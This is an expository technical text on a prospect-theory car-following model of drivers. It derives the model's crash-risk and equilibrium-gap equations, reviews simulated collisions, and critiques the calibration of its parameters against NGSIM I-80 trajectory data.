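$$U_{PT}(a)=x\left[w_m+\frac{1-w_m}{2}\,(1+\tanh x)\right](1+x^2)^{(\gamma-1)/2},\qquad x=\frac{a}{a_0}$$

The reference point is the driver's current speed, so accelerating is a gain and braking is a loss. For strong acceleration the formula approaches $x^{\gamma}$, and for hard braking it approaches $-w_m|x|^{\gamma}$. This is the value function used at the junction, with the same exponent for gains and losses. The tanh term blends the two halves smoothly around zero. With the values in the table, accelerating at 1 m/s² is worth +1.07 and braking at the same rate is worth −2.86.

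Fixing the reference point in advance answers the complaint that a modeller can move it to fit whatever drivers did, but it also leaves the simulated driver with no memory. A driver who has just slowed from 30 m/s to 10 m/s counts 10 m/s as neutral and feels no loss at being stuck there. The desired speed matters only through a separate limit on acceleration, $a_{max}(1-v/v_0)$, which falls to zero as the driver reaches that speed. *Multiregime sequential risk-taking model of car-following behavior* (2011) makes the driver somewhat more sensitive to circumstances by using two value functions and selecting between them at random, with odds that depend on how congested the road is.

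### The estimated chance of a crash

To estimate the risk of an acceleration, the driver imagines holding it for the whole time horizon while the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed. The driver knows that speed only roughly. The model represents the uncertainty as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8% of the speed, or 1.6 m/s at 20 m/s. The forecast counts as a crash if the vehicle ahead turns out to be slow enough for the gap to shrink to the minimum gap by the end of the horizon. The probability of this is

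$$p_c(a)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta v+\tfrac12 a\tau-(s-s_0)/\tau}{\alpha v}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\Delta v$ the closing speed and $s$ the gap. The term $(s-s_0)/\tau$ is the closing speed that would just use up the available gap.

Consider a driver travelling at 20 m/s, 39 m behind a vehicle at the same speed:

| | Brake at 0.5 m/s² | Hold speed | Accelerate at 0.5 m/s² |
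|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the change in speed | −1.48 | 0 | +0.84 |
| Estimated crash probability | 0.00000006 | 0.0000034 | 0.0001 |
| Crash penalty | −0.01 | −0.34 | −10.0 |
| Total utility | −1.48 | −0.34 | −9.2 |

Of these options, holding speed is the best. A gentle acceleration multiplies the estimated risk by about 30, which far outweighs the extra speed.

The model uses prospect theory's value function but leaves the crash probability undistorted. It omits probability weighting, which made the driver at the junction so wary of a 1% risk. A very large crash weight can have a similar effect. Adding Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function for losses, with their median exponent, would lengthen this driver's preferred gap from 39 m to about 47 m. Raising the crash weight from 100,000 to about 18 million would lengthen it by the same amount at this speed. The weighting function is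 unreliable for such tiny probabilities, so the exact figures are not reliable either. But a large crash weight could describe a driver who dreads crashes or one who overestimates how likely they are.

The uncertainty parameter describes how unsure drivers believe themselves to be. Raising it makes them keep farther back but does not make them misjudge anything. Real misjudgements need a different mechanism, such as the one that Treiber, Kesting and Helbing, in *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*, add to the IDM. Their simulated drivers act on wrong estimates of the gap and closing speed, with a typical error of 5% in the gap. Larger errors make traffic less stable. A modeller who wants a distracted driver should add errors of this kind, because raising the uncertainty parameter would produce a driver who knows about the distraction and compensates for it.

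The formula considers only the vehicle directly ahead. *Bridging the gap between micro-economics and micro-mobility* (2024) extends the approach to pedestrians and cyclists, who may have people on all sides. It calculates a collision probability for each surrounding person and uses the largest, which avoids calculating a joint probability.

### Choosing an acceleration

The driver usually picks an acceleration close to the best one. The probability density of choosing $a$ is

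$$f(a)=\frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\int e^{\beta U(a')}\,da'}$$

This is the noisily rational formula from the yellow-light study, applied to a continuous range of actions. A program does not need to evaluate the integral. When the rationality coefficient $\beta$ is large, the average choice is close to the acceleration $a^*$ with the highest utility, and the variance is approximately

$$\sigma_a^2=-\frac{1}{\beta\,U''(a^*)}$$

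Drivers are therefore most consistent where the utility has a sharp peak. For the driver in the example, the standard deviation of acceleration is about 0.1 m/s².

Finding $a^*$ means solving $U'(a)=0$, which generally has two solutions. The lower one is the best acceleration. The higher one is a minimum of the utility, beyond which a crash is already so nearly certain that accelerating harder adds almost no risk. In the example, this minimum is at about 6 m/s², which is more than the simulated car can reach, but a numerical solver can still converge to it from a poor initial guess.

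In the first section's worked example, a driver at 25 m/s is 50 m behind a vehicle at 22 m/s. The prospect-theory driver brakes at 1.01 m/s², the normal IDM driver at 1.19 m/s² and the IDM+ driver at 0.75 m/s². An observer would struggle to tell the three apart in an ordinary situation like this one.

The last step is to make the random deviations last. A driver who is pressing the pedal slightly too hard now will probably still be doing so a second later, and the model gives these deviations a correlation time of 20 s. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing use the same correlation time for their estimation errors, and their update rule works here as well:

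$$w_{t+\Delta t}=e^{-\Delta t/\tau_{corr}}\,w_t+\sqrt{\frac{2\Delta t}{\tau_{corr}}}\;\eta_t$$

Here $\eta_t$ is a new draw from a standard normal distribution at each step, and the driver's acceleration is $a^*+\sigma_a w_t$. The deviations $\sigma_a w_t$ would typically change the speed of the driver in the example by about 1.7 m/s over 20 s if the driver did not correct them. Independent deviations drawn every 0.1 s would mostly cancel out, changing the speed by only 0.14 m/s, and a shorter time step would reduce the change further. The correlation therefore removes the dependence on the time step that spoiled the repeated decision at the junction.

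### The equilibrium gap

In steady traffic everyone travels at the same speed and nobody accelerates, so the closing speed and the best acceleration are both zero. The gap must then be such that a slight increase in speed adds exactly as much crash penalty as value. At zero acceleration the value function has a slope of $(1+w_m)/(2a_0)$, midway between its slopes for gains and losses. Setting this equal to the slope of the crash penalty gives

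$$\frac{1+w_m}{2a_0}=\frac{w_c\,\tau}{2\alpha v}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\left[-\frac12\left(\frac{s-s_0}{\alpha v\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

and solving for the gap gives

$$s=s_0+\alpha v\tau\sqrt{2\ln\!\left[\frac{a_0\,\tau\,w_c}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(1+w_m)\,\alpha v}\right]}$$

At 20 m/s, $\alpha v\tau$ is 0.08 × 20 × 5 = 8 m. The expression in square brackets is about 24,900 and its logarithm is 10.12, so the square root is 4.50. The driver keeps 8 × 4.50 = 36 m beyond the minimum gap, or 39 m in all. The 36 m correspond to a net time gap of 1.80 s. (Including the minimum gap, the time gap is 1.95 s.)

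The other terms inside the logarithm are small compared with the crash weight $w_c$, so Hamdar and colleagues also approximate the net time gap as $\alpha\tau\sqrt{2\ln w_c}$. This gives 1.92 s at every speed. The full formula gives 1.86 s at 10 m/s and 1.76 s at 30 m/s, so the approximation is good enough for a first guess except at very low speeds.

The next table gives the equilibrium gap at 20 m/s when one parameter is half or double its normal value:

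| Parameter | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 39.9 m | 37.9 m |
| Crash weight | 37.7 m | 40.2 m |
| Uncertainty about the leader's speed | 21.6 m | 72.5 m |
| Time horizon | 20.4 m | 77.4 m |

The two parameters that sound most like personality traits hardly affect how closely a driver follows, because both are inside the logarithm. Following distance depends almost entirely on the time horizon and the uncertainty. A modeller who varies only the crash weight, hoping for a mix of tailgaters and cautious drivers, will get drivers who all follow at almost the same distance. The value exponent and the rationality coefficient do not appear in the formula.

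The normal values also describe a rather cautious driver. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing report that the most common time headways in dense but flowing traffic on German freeways are 0.9 to 1 s. Roughly halving either the time horizon or the uncertainty would bring the model's headway down to that range.

The preprint describes the free-road limit as a cap on the driver's acceleration, but the equation beside that description adds the two accelerations. The equilibrium formula is correct only for the cap. With the sum, the free-road term would add 0.5 m/s² of acceleration at 20 m/s, and the gap would settle at about 32 m instead of 39 m. A program should therefore use the smaller of the two accelerations.

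### Why loss aversion shortens the gap

In the table, a more loss-averse driver follows more closely, although in everyday use the term suggests caution. Greater loss aversion did make the driver more cautious at the junction, because the loss there was the possible conflict.

In the car-following model, a loss is a reduction in speed. Drivers must slow down briefly to widen the gap, and more loss-averse drivers give that loss more weight, so they accept more risk before slowing down. The crash penalty has its own weight outside the value function, so loss aversion does not increase it. If the model also multiplied the crash penalty by the loss-aversion coefficient, the effect would reverse and more loss-averse drivers would keep longer gaps.

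The effect is small at ordinary values. Raising loss aversion from 1 to 8 shortens the gap at 20 m/s from 40.6 m to 37.9 m. But the direction of the effect matters to anyone who uses loss aversion measured in a gambling experiment in this model. Simulated drivers who hate losing money would follow slightly more closely, and the experiment could not support that result.

Smoothing the value function also removes the range of acceptable gaps that loss aversion would produce under prospect theory. In Tversky and Kahneman's version, the curve has a sharp corner at the reference point. If the car-following model had kept a corner, with a slope of 1 for gains and 4 for losses, the driver would have held speed at any gap from 38.2 m to 40.6 m, because speeding up would add too much risk and slowing down would lose too much speed. Other researchers have proposed such ranges, on different grounds,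 to explain why real drivers keep the pedal still for seconds at a time.

### Breakdown and scattered flow

Traffic engineers usually judge a car-following model by the relation between flow (vehicles passing per hour) and density (vehicles per kilometre). As density increases, flow rises in proportion until drivers have to follow one another, then falls. If the time gap is the same at every speed, the falling part is a straight line and the graph is a triangle. The prospect-theory model has a nearly constant time gap, so its graph is nearly triangular. With vehicles 5 m long, the equilibrium formula gives a flow of about 1,770 vehicles per hour per lane at 30 m/s, slightly below the capacity of about 1,900 that Hamdar and colleagues report.

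The triangle is weak evidence for prospect theory, because any model with a constant desired time gap produces one. A 2020 follow-up, *A behavioral microeconomic foundation for car-following models*, obtained the same shape from two other utility functions.

Hamdar and colleagues simulated a two-lane freeway, joined by a one-lane ramp 10 km from its start, to see whether traffic would break down. They combined their model with MOBIL, an established lane-changing model, and recorded flow and density over one-minute intervals at 6, 9 and 10 km. The 6 km data show a sharp breakdown, in which flow suddenly drops and the congested measurements then scatter widely. The 9 and 10 km data show a smoother transition. Real detectors record both patterns, but the description of the simulation is inconsistent about whether the three cases differ in detector position or ramp position.

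A second experiment tested whether differences between drivers add to the scatter. Vehicles entered a 10 km two-lane freeway at random intervals, and the program created a bottleneck by letting vehicles brake abruptly. All drivers had the same parameters in one version, while in the other the parameters followed normal distributions across drivers. With varied drivers, the measurements were only slightly more scattered and still formed a triangle. Most of the scatter therefore comes from the disturbances and the random choices.

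Simpler models can produce these patterns too. The basic IDM reproduces the main types of freeway jam. According to *Stochastic factors and string stability of traffic flow* (2022), adding noise to the IDM produces oscillations under conditions where the ordinary IDM is stable. The same paper discusses a variant in which the desired time gap varies at random, so drivers at the same speed keep different gaps. This can also produce scattered congested flow.

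The platoon experiments provide the most informative comparison. To match how speed fluctuations grow from car to car in these experiments, the IDM needs random variation. In *The Intelligent Driver Model with Stochasticity*, Treiber and Kesting (2017) tested two sources of variation against an experiment in China in which the lead car travelled at 30 km/h. Random noise in the acceleration matched the measurements almost quantitatively. The match was slightly better with "action points", where drivers hold their acceleration constant until the model's value has changed by more than a random threshold of up to 1.2 m/s².

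Noise also worked with two other car-following models, so the result does not depend on the IDM. Action points resemble the band of acceptable gaps that a sharp corner in the value function would create. The prospect-theory model smooths this corner, so it leaves out a feature that might have improved its match with real platoons.

Treiber and Kesting conclude that, at car speeds, noise produces realistic waves only if the traffic is already close to instability. Korbmacher, Khound and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics*, found an exception. They simulated a well-known experiment in which 22 cars drove round a 230 m circular track, using a model that damps out small disturbances whatever its parameter values. Stop-and-go waves still appeared when they added enough noise to the drivers' measurements of the gap. The results probably differ because of the model,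 which responds to the gap in a strongly nonlinear way, so a large disturbance can grow even though a small one dies out.

Hamdar and colleagues showed in simulations that a driver model based on prospect theory can produce realistic congestion. They did not run a simpler model with similar noise through the same ramp and bottleneck, so their results do not show whether the value function produces that congestion.

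### Collisions that nobody scripted

Collisions were a main reason for building the model. Before the 2015 paper, Hamdar and Mahmassani's *Colliding Particles* (2009) had compared how well several major acceleration models represented congestion and accidents. To study crashes in the new model, Hamdar and colleagues returned to the freeway with the abrupt bottleneck and changed one parameter at a time. The set-up included sudden braking at the bottleneck, but whether a vehicle then hit the one ahead depended on the drivers.

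| Parameter changed | Setting | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion, same for all | 0.5, 1 or 3 | 0 |
| | 0.1 | 9 |
| Loss aversion, varied | mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | 30 |
| | mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.5 | 9 |
| Crash weight, same for all | 0.5, 5, 500 or 50,000 | 0 |
| Reaction time, same for all | 1, 1.3 or 2 s | 0 |
| | 5 s | 27 |
| Reaction time, varied | mean 1 s, standard deviation 0.5 s | 0 |
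| | mean 2 s, standard deviation 1 s | 249 |
| Time horizon, with a reaction time of 1.3 s | 1 s for all | 4 |
| | mean 4 s, standard deviation 0.5 s | 0 |
| | mean 4 s, standard deviation 1.5 s | 4 |

When every driver took 2 s to react, there were no collisions, and when every driver took 5 s, there were 27. A mixture of reaction times averaging 2 s produced 249. Differences between neighbouring drivers seem to be more dangerous here than uniformly slow reactions, which is a good reason to include them in tests of automated vehicles. However, Hamdar and colleagues give only one count for each setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also don't report the number of vehicles or the length of the simulated period, so the counts can't be converted into crash rates.

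Lower loss aversion lengthens the equilibrium gap, yet the collisions occurred when loss aversion was very low. Hamdar and colleagues suggest that drivers who hardly mind losing speed brake hard, and the driver behind may not react in time. The formula probably adds to the problem. At a loss aversion of 0.1, the smoothed value function gives braking at 2 m/s² a value of −0.13 and braking at 1 m/s² a value of −0.16, so the driver prefers the harder braking even before considering the risk of a crash. This preference is a side effect of the smoothing and has no counterpart in prospect theory. Some drivers in the varied populations would also have had values of loss aversion this low.

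The result for the crash weight, which represents how much a driver cares about crashing, is harder to explain. Reducing it from 100,000 to 0.5 caused no collisions. But with a crash weight of 0.5 and the other parameters at their normal values, the equilibrium formula has no solution above about 2.5 m/s, because the penalty never rises steeply enough to outweigh the value of more speed. According to the equations, such a driver should keep accelerating into the vehicle ahead. Something outside the published equations may have prevented collisions, so anyone who codes the model should check this case before using the crash weight to create reckless drivers.

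The short horizon has a simpler explanation. At 20 m/s, a driver who looks only 1 s ahead settles at a net time gap of about 0.33 s. With a reaction time of 1.3 s, that driver is unlikely to stop in time if the vehicle ahead brakes hard.

Some simpler models produce collisions without representing any psychology. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025) simulated five models on 60 recorded car-following sequences. Two of them, the optimal velocity model and the full velocity difference model, produced collisions with the vehicle ahead in two of the sequences. Both adjust the driver's speed towards one that suits the gap, but neither enforces a minimum distance. The other three models, including the IDM, had no collisions. Reaction delays can also cause collisions. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing note that the optimal velocity model with a delay avoids them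 only if the reaction time is unrealistically short.

Real drivers do better than that, partly because they watch more than one vehicle. When Treiber, Kesting and Helbing let simulated drivers respond to several vehicles ahead and allow for their own delay, long platoons remained stable with reaction times of up to 1.5 s. The prospect-theory driver responds only to the vehicle directly ahead. Real drivers might have avoided some of the 249 collisions by seeing brake lights farther up the road.

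## Estimating prospect-theory parameters from recorded trajectories

The starting values for the prospect-theory model describe a single driver. To simulate drivers who differ as real ones do, a modeller needs values for individual people. Researchers cannot observe a person's loss aversion directly in a video of a freeway, so they look for the values that make a simulated driver move like a recorded one.

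### The calibration procedure

Calibration usually has five steps:

1. Pair each recorded vehicle with the one ahead of it, and discard pairs that are too brief or include a lane change.
2. Put a simulated follower behind the recorded leader, with the real follower's initial gap and speed, and let the model drive it.
3. Measure how far the simulated trajectory departs from the recorded one.
4. Change the parameter values and repeat, until the error stops falling.
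5. Test the fitted values on trajectories that played no part in the fit, preferably from other drivers.

This is a global calibration because it evaluates a whole simulated trajectory at once. *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (Kurtc and Treiber, 2016) compares it with two alternatives. Local calibration fits the model's response at each moment directly, without simulating the whole journey. Platoon calibration simulates several vehicles in a row behind one recorded leader, so errors in one vehicle's simulated motion affect the vehicles behind it.

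Step 3 needs an error measure. Modellers normally compare gaps, because a simulated gap that is right throughout implies the right speed as well. If they compare speeds instead, a small but persistent error can build up into a large error in the gap. There are also several ways to average the error. For speeds, the three usual measures are

$$F_{rel}=\sqrt{\left\langle\left(\frac{v_{sim}-v}{v}\right)^2\right\rangle},\qquad F_{abs}=\sqrt{\frac{\left\langle(v_{sim}-v)^2\right\rangle}{\langle v\rangle^2}},\qquad F_{mix}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{\langle v\rangle}\left\langle\frac{(v_{sim}-v)^2}{v}\right\rangle}$$

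where $v$ is the recorded speed, $v_{sim}$ the simulated speed, and the angle brackets mean an average over the trajectory. Suppose a driver spends half the time at 2 m/s and half at 20 m/s, and the simulated speed is wrong by 1 m/s in only one of the halves:

| | Relative error | Absolute error | Mixed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in the slow half | 35% | 6% | 15% |
| Wrong in the fast half | 4% | 6% | 5% |

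The relative measure gives most weight to errors in slow traffic. The absolute measure gives errors of the same size equal weight in slow and fast traffic, and the mixed measure falls between the two. The relative and mixed measures both divide by the recorded speed, so they are undefined when the real vehicle stops.

Fitted parameter values can depend on the error measure used in calibration. In *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, Kesting and Treiber (2008) fitted the IDM and the Velocity Difference Model to city driving recorded by a car with a radar sensor. The IDM's fitted values were fairly robust to the choice of measure, but those of the Velocity Difference Model depended strongly on it, which makes them a poor description of the driver.

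*A Bayesian Programming Approach to Car-following Model Calibration and Validation* (2023) cites a suggestion that genetic algorithms may be the most common way to search for parameter values in traffic simulation. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate parameter sets, combines the better ones, makes random changes and repeats. It copes with an error that has several local minima, where a method that only moves downhill could get stuck. The paper uses Bayesian inference instead, which produces a range of plausible values for each parameter. This helps with psychological models because a very wide range shows the modeller that the data barely constrain that parameter, whereas a genetic algorithm always returns a best value, however little the data favour it over the others.

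### The I-80 recordings

Hamdar, Mahmassani and Treiber published the main calibration of the prospect-theory model in 2015, using part of the NGSIM trajectory data. On 13 April 2005, seven cameras on a 30-storey building in Emeryville, near San Francisco, filmed northbound traffic on Interstate 80. Software extracted the positions of 5,678 vehicles from the video, ten times a second, over three 15-minute periods of the afternoon rush. Hamdar and colleagues used the periods starting at 4:00 pm (2,052 vehicles) and 5:00 pm (1,836 vehicles).

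The filmed stretch is about 500 m long and includes an on-ramp. A vehicle averaging 10 m/s crosses it in 50 s, so each driver's recording is short. Traffic was congested, so the data are useful for studying car-following but give little evidence about how drivers behave on an open road.

The gaps are the weakest part of the data. Software located the vehicles in the images, and the gap is the distance between two front bumpers minus the leader's length. In dense traffic, a position error of a few metres is a large part of the gap, and some calculated gaps were negative, as if the vehicles overlapped. Hamdar and colleagues therefore fitted speeds instead of gaps, using the mixed error, although following distance is the main thing the model is supposed to explain. For one driver whose fit they show in detail, the error was 12% in speed but 29% in the gap.

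Kurtc and Treiber could use gaps as well as speeds because they used a version of the I-80 data that other researchers had reconstructed, removing outliers, physically impossible values and inconsistencies between neighbouring vehicles. That version is a better starting point than the raw data for repeating the calibration.

### The 2015 fit

For each driver, the genetic algorithm adjusted the model's seven main parameters and a reaction time. It began with ten candidate sets close to the starting values. In each round it combined them into 90 new sets, made random changes at a rate of 10%, and kept the best ten of the 100. The search stopped when the error fell to 15%, or after 20 rounds in a row without an improvement of more than 0.01. Hamdar and colleagues then summarised the results for drivers whose final error was below 30%.

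| Parameter | Starting value | Mean, 4:00 pm (standard deviation) | Mean, 5:00 pm (standard deviation) | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value exponent | 0.3 | 0.33 (0.34) | 0.32 (0.35) | 0–1.9 |
| Loss aversion | 4 | 3.97 (2.65) | 3.85 (2.62) | 0.2–9.9 |
| Crash weight | 100,000 | 97,077 (21,144) | 97,556 (22,060) | 50,000–149,000 |
| Uncertainty about the leader's speed | 0.08 | 0.077 (0.039) | 0.077 (0.035) | 0.01–0.46 |
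| Time horizon (s) | 5 | 5.09 (1.99) | 5.04 (1.96) | 1–10.9 |
| Rationality coefficient | 5 | 5.33 (2.10) | 5.37 (2.33) | 1–10.9 |
| Correlation time (s) | 20 | 19.98 (4.54) | 20.00 (4.45) | 10–29 |
| Reaction time (s) | not given | 0.59 (0.69) | 0.66 (0.73) | 0–3.2 |

Hamdar and colleagues conclude that drivers differ widely and give losses of speed about four times the weight of gains. Every distribution had a clear peak and a wide spread, but none matched a standard statistical distribution. The 30% limit affects the result because it removes the drivers whom the model describes worst, who may well include the most unusual ones. Hamdar and colleagues do not say how many drivers it removed.

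To validate the model, every driver in one period was assigned the most common parameter values from the other. The mean error was 33% for the first period and 31% for the second, about twice the 15% at which the search could stop. Around half of the drivers had errors below 30%, but the worst errors were around 200%. This tests how well one set of typical values works for all drivers, but not whether the values fitted to a particular driver predict what that driver does next.

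Hamdar and colleagues also used the two kinds of error to separate differences between drivers from changes within a driver. The squared error that remains after fitting each driver individually sets an upper limit on within-driver variation. They attribute the extra error from using common values to differences between drivers:

| | Squared error with common values | Squared error with individual values | Share remaining after individual fits |
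|---|---|---|---|
| 4:00 pm | 548.8 | 118.4 | 22% |
| 5:00 pm | 390.1 | 102.7 | 26% |

By this account, differences between drivers account for roughly three quarters of the error. Kesting and Treiber reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2008. Their fits had errors of 11 to 29%, and when they applied one trajectory's parameters to another, they found that variation within individual drivers explained much of the error.

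The 2015 split probably overstates the differences between drivers. Combining the most common value of each parameter may not give the single set that best fits all drivers, and any resulting error is counted as a difference between drivers. A driver's style also has little time to change over 500 m of road, and eight adjustable parameters can absorb some of the change that does occur. The better evidence for lasting differences is still the similarity that Kujanpää and colleagues found between the two halves of a driver's trajectory.

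### Estimates that stayed near the starting values

The fitted means are almost the same as the starting values. The mean correlation time changed from 20 s to 19.98 s in one period and stayed at 20 s in the other. Loss aversion changed by less than 1% and by 4% in the two periods, and the crash weight by 3% and 2%.

The most likely explanation is that the data hardly constrained these parameters. The search began near the starting values and could stop as soon as the error reached 15%, so a driver whom those values already described fairly well would keep values close to them. Random changes would spread the results out on both sides without shifting the average. The fitted crash weights range from 50,000 to 149,000 and the correlation times from 10 s to 29 s, which suggests that the search limited each parameter to between 0.5 and 1.5 times its starting value. If the results followed a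 triangular distribution between those limits, peaking at the starting value, the standard deviations would be about 20,400 for the crash weight and 4.1 s for the correlation time, close to the reported values of about 21,000 to 22,000 and 4.5 s.

A more favourable explanation is that the starting values may themselves have come from data. Hamdar, Treiber and Mahmassani (2009), in *Calibration of a Stochastic Car-Following Model Using Trajectory Data*, had already fitted the same model with a genetic algorithm and obtained what they considered acceptable estimates. If the 2015 search began from rounded versions of those estimates, it should have ended near them. But this agreement would confirm the earlier values only if the 2015 search could also have reached them from a different starting point. A simple check would be to start the search with a loss aversion of 1 and a crash weight of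 a million, and see whether the means return to 4 and 100,000.

The correlations between the fitted parameters suggest that the data influenced some of them. Drivers with a longer fitted time horizon tended to have a higher value exponent, with a correlation of 0.40 in the first period and 0.34 in the second. Because this pattern appears in two separate groups of drivers, it is unlikely to be an accident of the search, though it may come from the model's equations rather than from the drivers. The crash weight and the correlation time had correlations between −0.07 and 0.07 with every other parameter in both periods. Hamdar and colleagues regard low correlations as a welcome sign that the parameters are independent, but values that the search had scattered at random would also be uncorrelated.

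The two parameters that control randomness are also hard to estimate, because the simulated and real drivers make random deviations at different moments. Suppose that the model is otherwise perfect and that random deviations give the real speed a variance of $\sigma^2$. A simulated driver with deviations of the right size then has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2+\sigma^2=2\sigma^2$, while one with no deviations has an error of only $\sigma^2$. Minimising the squared error therefore favours a driver who is too steady. It also favours candidate parameter sets that happen to produce deviations at the right times. Finally, a recording of 50 to 100 s gives little information about a correlation time of 20 s, since it contains only a few independent deviations.

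*Challenges in Applying Calibration Methods to Stochastic Traffic Models* shows that these difficulties can arise even with perfect data. It combined one deterministic car-following rule with four kinds of noise, generated artificial trajectories, and then tried to calibrate the models to them. The same kind of test would be a sensible first step for the prospect-theory model. It would simulate drivers with known parameter values, add camera errors like those in the I-80 data, and check which values the search recovers.

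### What following distance reveals

The equations also show which parameters a recording of steady traffic could reveal. The next table varies one parameter at a time over the values that Hamdar and colleagues reported. It leaves the rest at their starting values, which give a net time gap (excluding the minimum gap) of 1.80 s at 20 m/s:

| Parameter | Values | Net time gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
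| Loss aversion, full range | 0.2 to 9.9 | 1.92 to 1.73 s |
| Crash weight, full range | 50,000 to 149,000 | 1.74 to 1.84 s |
| Speed uncertainty, one standard deviation either side | 0.038 to 0.117 | 0.9 to 2.6 s |
| Time horizon, one standard deviation either side | 3.1 to 7.1 s | 1.1 to 2.6 s |

Varying loss aversion over its full range, from a driver who hardly minds slowing down to one who strongly dislikes it, changes the gap by less than 4 m. Varying the crash weight over its full range changes the gap by about 2 m. Errors in the camera data could easily hide differences of this size, and a fit to speeds is even less likely to detect them. A driver who goes just 0.2 m/s slower falls back an extra 4 m over 20 s. That is a 1% difference in speed, and the search could stop with an error of 15%.

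Loss aversion and the crash weight also offset each other exactly in steady traffic. The equilibrium gap depends on the crash weight divided by one plus the loss aversion, so any two drivers with the same ratio keep the same gap at every speed. For example, with the other parameters at their starting values, a driver with a loss aversion of 1.5 and a crash weight of 50,000 follows at 39 m when travelling at 20 m/s, and so does a driver with a loss aversion of 6.4 and a crash weight of 148,000. Both pairs of values lie within the fitted ranges.

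Sudden changes in traffic might be expected to tell them apart, but the model's equations give almost the same response:

| Situation at 20 m/s, with a 39 m gap | Loss aversion 1.5, crash weight 50,000 | Loss aversion 6.4, crash weight 148,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader 3 m/s slower | brakes at 1.29 m/s² | brakes at 1.22 m/s² |
| Leader 10 m/s slower | brakes at 4.26 m/s² | brakes at 4.21 m/s² |
| Leader 3 m/s faster | accelerates at 0.5 m/s² | accelerates at 0.5 m/s² |

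The estimated crash probability rises so steeply with acceleration that it largely determines how hard both drivers brake, while the free-road limit determines how hard they accelerate. This limit is looser at 10 m/s, but the drivers still accelerate at similar rates (1.0 and 0.9 m/s²) behind a leader who is 3 m/s faster. In steady following, the second driver's acceleration typically deviates at random by 0.08 m/s², compared with 0.15 m/s² for the first. Lowering the second driver's rationality coefficient from 5 to about 1.5 removes this difference too, and the two drivers would then be very hard to distinguish even with much better cameras.

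Speed uncertainty and the time horizon also trade off. A driver who looks far ahead but is confident about the leader's speed can keep the same gap as one who looks only a little way ahead but is unsure. Unlike the previous pair, these drivers respond very differently when they catch up with somebody:

| Time horizon | Speed uncertainty | Net time gap at 20 m/s | Braking when the leader is 3 m/s slower |
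|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 14.1% | 1.80 s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 5 s | 8.0% | 1.80 s | 1.2 m/s² |
| 8 s | 4.8% | 1.80 s | 0.7 m/s² |

A driver with a short time horizon $\tau$ has less time to correct the closing speed and so must brake harder. In the model, each extra metre per second of closing speed adds roughly $2/\tau$ to the deceleration. Recordings that include approaches to slower vehicles can therefore separate the two parameters if the gaps are accurate, but recordings of only steady following cannot.

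In the 2015 results, the correlation between the two estimates was −0.18 in the first period and −0.24 in the second. These weak correlations don't rule out a strong trade-off, because they compare the best values found for different drivers and so mix any trade-off with real differences between people. To isolate the trade-off, a modeller needs to know how the uncertainties in the two estimates are related for one driver. *Advanced Calibration of Car-following Models* provides a method for this and applies it to vehicles filmed from a helicopter over a Dutch motorway. The method uses maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the recorded driving most probable. It also allows for the similarity between successive errors in a trajectory, and gives each estimate a standard error and its correlations with the others. A loss-aversion estimate of 4 with a standard error of 5, for example,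 would be too uncertain to interpret.

### Crash probabilities far below the laboratory range

Because the car-following model leaves out probability weighting, a high fitted crash weight may partly reflect a driver's exaggeration of small risks.

Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function shows how large the exaggeration might be. When a probability $p$ is very small, the function is close to $p^{\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the weighting exponent, so it inflates the probability by a factor of about $p^{\delta-1}$. The table gives the inflation for their two median exponents:

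| Actual probability | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.69 (losses) | 4 times | 17 times | 72 times |
| Exponent 0.61 (gains) | 5.5 times | 36 times | 219 times |

Tversky and Kahneman's probability-weighting exponents, 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, give similar results at 1 in 100, the lowest probability in their table of gambles. At one in a million, the lower exponent inflates the probability about three times as much as the higher one, and a modeller cannot determine from their student participants' choices which exponent is right. A crash is a loss, which favours 0.69, but both exponents are group medians, and individual drivers will differ.

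Recorded trajectories can't show whether a driver inflates the risk of a crash or dreads a crash more, because the two can produce the same crash penalty. A driver who inflates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 72 has the same penalty as one who judges the risk accurately but dreads a crash 72 times as much.

The match is imperfect at some probabilities because the inflation shrinks as the risk grows. In principle, an observer could detect this by watching the same driver at very different levels of risk. However, speed uncertainty can produce a similar effect. In the tail of a normal distribution, raising a probability to the power 0.69 is much like making the distribution 20% wider. Raising the speed uncertainty from 8% to about 10% lengthens the preferred gap at 20 m/s to about 47 m, just as adding the weighting function did. A driver who worries too much about unlikely crashes may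 therefore look, in the fitted values, like one who is unsure of the lead car's speed.

### Comparison with other utility functions

Even if the individual parameters are hard to recover, prospect theory might still describe car-following better than a rival theory. *A behavioral microeconomic foundation for car-following models*, a July 2019 conference paper, tested this by comparing the prospect-theory value function with two other utility functions, constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) and an exponential variant of it, within the same general framework. CRRA is a standard assumption in economics, under which a person's willingness to risk a given fraction of their wealth does not depend on how wealthy they are. In its usual form, it has no reference point and gives no extra weight to losses.

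The study calibrated and validated the models on 1,000 individual trajectory sets. It again used a genetic algorithm, but with a mixed error in the spacing between vehicles rather than in their speeds, which is a better test of following distance. All three functions gave acceptable errors. Prospect utility fitted best, followed by the exponential variant and plain CRRA.

The simulations gave a less clear result. Prospect utility and the exponential variant both produced more realistic stop-and-go waves than plain CRRA, and both could reproduce all the congestion patterns seen on real roads. Realistic waves are therefore no reason to prefer prospect theory to the exponential form. The exponential variant made drivers more sensitive to the vehicle ahead and more inclined to slow down, which lowered the capacity of the road.

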